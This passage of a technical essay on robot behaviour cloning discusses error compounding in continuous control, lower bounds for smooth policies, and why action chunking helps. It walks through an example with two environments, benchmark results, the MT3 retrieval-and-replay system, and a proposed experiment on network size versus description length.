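The earlier horizon bounds count the episodes in which the policy and the expert choose different actions at any point. This count can be useless when actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action after n examples but almost never matches it exactly, so nearly every episode is counted. A bound for continuous actions therefore has to measure how much small errors grow over an episode.

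In their theorem, a policy is simple if it meets three conditions:

- Its average action is a smooth function of the state. A small change in the state changes the action by at most L times as much, and a second constant, M, limits how sharply the function bends.
- Any random noise in its actions has the same distribution in every state.
- It depends only on the current state, and not on the time or on earlier states.

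Being simple here does not mean having a short description in bits. A smooth function can need an enormous table to describe it, and a program of a few lines can produce sudden jumps.

The theorem also assumes that the environment is stable, so that the effects of a disturbance die away. Let x and x′ be two trajectories in the same environment, with actions u and u′. There are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

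‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ C·ρ^(t−k)·‖u_k − u′_k‖,

where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t. This must hold both when the robot's actions ignore the state and when the expert is in control. The learner doesn't know the environment's dynamics and can't practise in it.

Under these assumptions, there is a family of problems in which some learner can reduce the error on the expert's states to order ε_n, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows. But for every learner that returns a simple policy, at least one problem in the family gives an expected extra cost of at least

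c · min(1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(M·L²)),

where c is a constant. At a horizon of 200, the factor 1.05^H is about 17,000. The second term limits how large the guaranteed cost can get. This limit is lower for less smooth policies, which have larger L and M, so the theorem leaves room for them to do better.

### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses pairs of environments that the demonstrations can't tell apart. In one such pair, the state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the action of two numbers, u and v:

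- Environment A: next x = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, and next y = −0.6x + 0.2y + v.
- Environment B: next x = −0.9x + 0.6y + u, and next y = 0.2y + v.

Both environments are stable without any control. In A, x would grow by itself, but y pushes it back.

Suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. In both environments, the expert chooses u = −0.6y and v = 0, which keeps x at zero while y shrinks. The demonstrations are therefore identical in A and B, and they don't show how the expert would correct a nonzero x. Near zero, a smooth policy that fits them is approximately u = ax − 0.6y for some number a. The term −0.6y cancels the effect of y on x, including the push that made A stable, so each step multiplies x by 1.4 + a in A and by −0.9 + a in B.

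| Value of a | Multiplier in A | Multiplier in B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 0 | −2.3 |
| −0.25 | 1.15 | −1.15 |
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0 |

No value of a makes the error shrink in both environments. With the best compromise, a = −0.25, an initial error of 0.001 in x grows to more than 1 after 50 steps. Preferring sparsity would mean choosing a = 0, which works in B but fails in A.

The growth needs an initial error. In the full proof, some demonstrations start in another region, where the expert follows an unknown curved function. The learner can't learn this function exactly from finitely many demonstrations, and its mistakes there push x away from zero. Simchowitz and colleagues note that purely linear experts wouldn't work in the proof, because the learner could copy them exactly after enough demonstrations.

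An expert with a short program may be equally easy to copy. If the robot stores its actions with finite precision, the Occam bound still applies, and a learner that matches the expert exactly has no error to amplify. The theorem therefore doesn't show that preferring short policies fails.

### Policies that escape the bound

Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways for a policy to avoid exponential growth in examples of this kind. Applied to the two environments above, they work as follows:

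- **Using the time.** The policy alternates between a = −1.4 and a = 0.9. Within two steps, one of these sets x to zero in whichever environment the robot is in, and x then stays there.
- **Using memory.** The result of one step shows which environment it is, so the policy can then apply the right correction.
- **Noise that depends on the state.** The policy picks one of the two corrections at random at each step. It has an even chance of removing the error each time, and the size of its random choices depends on x.
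- **Sudden changes.** The policy uses one correction in some ranges of x and the other in the ranges between them, with ever narrower ranges close to zero. If a wrong correction enlarges x, the robot moves into a range where it uses the right one.

All these policies have short programs. A program that alternates between two rules is only a few bits longer than one that uses either rule alone. A preference for short descriptions could therefore allow these policies, including some that a preference for smoothness would exclude.

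More complicated policies don't always prevent exponential error growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the environment may be unstable without control, the error over H steps can grow as 2^H for any policy learned from the demonstrations, however complicated. But if the expert's states are spread widely enough, ordinary behaviour cloning with a smooth policy avoids exponential growth.

They also simulated the stable environment from their proof. As ordinary behaviour cloning trained, its validation loss fell, but the policy made larger errors when it was run. Park and Levine found that success could improve while validation loss got worse, so validation loss was not a good guide to performance in either case. In the simulation, diffusion policies, which also turn random noise into actions, did better than ordinary cloning. Carrying out four or eight actions at a time improved them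 further.

### Why action chunks help

A policy that plans several actions at once bases the later ones on an earlier state, so it isn't simple in the theorem's sense. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the environment is stable without control. During a chunk, the robot doesn't react to its errors, so the environment has time to reduce them. In the example above, if the robot carries out 25 planned actions that ignore x, an error in x shrinks to about 7 per cent of its initial size in either environment.

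Many robots meet the stability condition because a fast built-in controller moves the arm to each position that the policy outputs. For less stable environments, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the expert's actions while recording some of the demonstrations, so that the recordings show how the expert corrects small deviations. Changing the data is necessary because the lower bound for unstable environments applies to every policy learned from ordinary demonstrations.

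Chunks can also help a policy imitate human habits, such as pausing. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a robot opens a drawer. The human demonstrators paused for several steps at the handle before pulling. A policy that depends only on the current state can't track how many steps have passed, so it has some chance of pulling at each one. It therefore can't reproduce even a short plan such as "wait ten steps, then pull", whereas a chunk can include the whole pause.

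Lazzati and colleagues then tested whether the robot has to execute a whole chunk. They trained policies to predict chunks, but at each step the robot took only the action predicted from the state a set number of steps earlier. This delay was fixed in one version and chosen at random at each step in another. The table gives success rates in per cent. Libero-90 contains 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, Libero-10 is a smaller set from the same benchmark, and the last two rows are harder tasks from the Robomimic benchmark.

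| Tasks | Current state only | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay was enough on the Libero tasks, even though the policy still chose a new action at every step. Lazzati and colleagues explain that an earlier state has had less time to drift from the expert's path, so predictions from it are more reliable. For smooth environments, they prove that the error of a policy that uses the current state can grow as 2^H, where H is the horizon. With a chunk or delay of k steps, the error grows at most on the order of (k + 1)^(H/k), if the policy predicts the expert's actions accurately that far ahead. For H = 200 and k = 100, this is about 10,000, compared with about 10^60 for 2^H.

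In the Robomimic tasks, chunks did better than a fixed delay. The researchers attribute this to an effect like that of an ensemble, a group of models that together predict better than a typical member. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different earlier states. A random delay also uses all these predictions, which explains why it nearly matched chunks on Tool Hang.

Park and Levine found the same general pattern with their scripts. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current state almost always failed, even with a continuous stream of data. A random delay of up to nine steps worked well, though not as well as chunks. When the script made a new plan at every step, so that its actions no longer depended on an old plan, the advantage of chunks shrank but didn't disappear, so both the expert's hidden plans and the growth of errors seem to matter.

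A policy could also infer the expert's plan from its recent history. Policies given the last 24 states fitted the demonstrations better but succeeded less often. This could be due to causal confusion, or to the larger input, which can differ from the demonstrations in more ways.

When both policies planned actions in chunks, the more elaborate flow-matching policy succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at the easiest block task, compared with 88 per cent for a policy that always gives the same chunk in the same state. On that task, planning ahead mattered far more than the ability to vary actions.

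### Built-in structure and a thousand tasks

Following the nearest demonstration is only a possible explanation for Park and Levine's overfitted networks, but it is the explicit method in Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*. Their system, MT3, stores every demonstration. Given a new task, it does the following:

1. It uses the written instruction to find demonstrations of the same skill.
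2. It picks the one in which the object's shape and position are most similar.
3. It estimates how the object has moved since that demonstration, and brings the gripper to the corresponding starting position.
4. It replays the recorded movement.

The researchers compared MT3 with a single neural network that learns the whole movement by behaviour cloning. They also tested three methods that, like MT3, split the task into reaching the starting position and handling the object, but use a network trained by behaviour cloning for one or both phases. The comparison took 3,450 trials on a real robot.

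MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than every other method did with 50. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, the methods that split the task into two phases were about ten times as data-efficient as the single network. Splitting helped even when networks trained by behavioral cloning handled both phases, so the benefit didn't come only from replaying demonstrations.

The two-phase methods improved quickly up to ten demonstrations per task and levelled off near 50, while the single network improved faster between ten and 50. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the single network to overtake the two-phase methods eventually, but it didn't in these tests.

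Variety also helped the single network, which performed about as well after learning 50 tasks from 150 demonstrations as after learning 12 tasks from 600. MT3 became worse at familiar tasks when the researchers spread 150 demonstrations over more tasks, because it more often had to choose between a similar object and a similar position. But it became better at unfamiliar objects, because its memory was more likely to contain a similar one.

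In the largest test, the researchers gave MT3 one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks, which took 17 hours in total to record. It succeeded in 78.25 per cent of attempts at these tasks and 68 per cent of attempts at 100 tasks with new objects. On tasks that tolerate small errors, such as wiping and stirring, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Inserting a plug was harder, because the robot can't correct its position during the replay. MT3 also can't combine two demonstrations when the right movement lies between them.

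MT3's structure works like a restricted class of policies. It helps when data are scarce, but more demonstrations can't widen that class. However, MT3 takes many bits to describe, because it stores every demonstration and uses a pretrained position estimator. Its advantage comes from assumptions about how objects and movements relate, which would be useful even if they took many bits to write down.

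Dreczkowski and colleagues also tuned the size of the cloned networks separately for each amount of data. The comparison is therefore not between a small network and a large one, and a poor choice of size alone doesn't explain why the single network did worse.

### Many weights and complicated functions

The expert in Park and Levine's experiments is a script, and its source code is surely far shorter than their largest networks, which take up about two gigabytes at 32 bits per weight. Together, the script and the simulator fully describe how the demonstrations arise, so the results don't show that the robot needs a policy with a long description.

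But the script keeps a plan in memory, while the network has to infer a suitable chunk from the current state. A short program could do this by running the script many times and keeping the runs that pass through that state, but it would be far too slow for a robot. A network with a fixed number of layers may need many more weights to do the same quickly.

Extra weights may also make a function easier to learn without making it more complicated, as extra memory states did in experiments by Li, Xu and colleagues. Neural networks' preference for simple functions could have a similar effect in robot policies.

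The overfitting results are better evidence that complexity helps. A policy whose loss falls on its training demonstrations but rises on others has probably stored details of individual recordings. If overfitting goes with longer descriptions here, as it did in the image experiments of Yang, Shi and colleagues, the later, more successful policies were more complex than the earlier ones. This is a guess, because Park and Levine did not measure description length or smoothness. Their policies also use action chunks and state-dependent noise, so the lower bound for simple policies doesn't apply to them.

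An experiment could separate the effects of network size and description length by varying them independently. Researchers could train networks of several sizes on OCBench, each with several strengths of a penalty on the information stored in the weights, and repeat this for different numbers of demonstrations. They could estimate each policy's description length by encoding the demonstrations in blocks, as Yang, Shi and colleagues did with image labels. The token-predicting version of the policy would suit this because it gives a probability to each token. Each block should contain whole demonstrations, since the steps within a demonstration are not independent.

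If larger networks succeed more often than smaller ones with the same description length, the extra weights help training or allow faster computation. If policies with longer descriptions succeed more often at a fixed network size, the task benefits from more complicated policies. The runs with few demonstrations would show whether the best description length grows with the amount of data.

A test requiring fewer resources would be to train a small network to copy the large policy's actions in a very large number of states, including states the small network itself reaches. If the copy succeeds as often as the original, the large network helped with learning from the demonstrations but wasn't needed to represent the final policy. If the copy succeeds less often, the result is less clear, because a small network may be able to represent the policy even if training doesn't find it.
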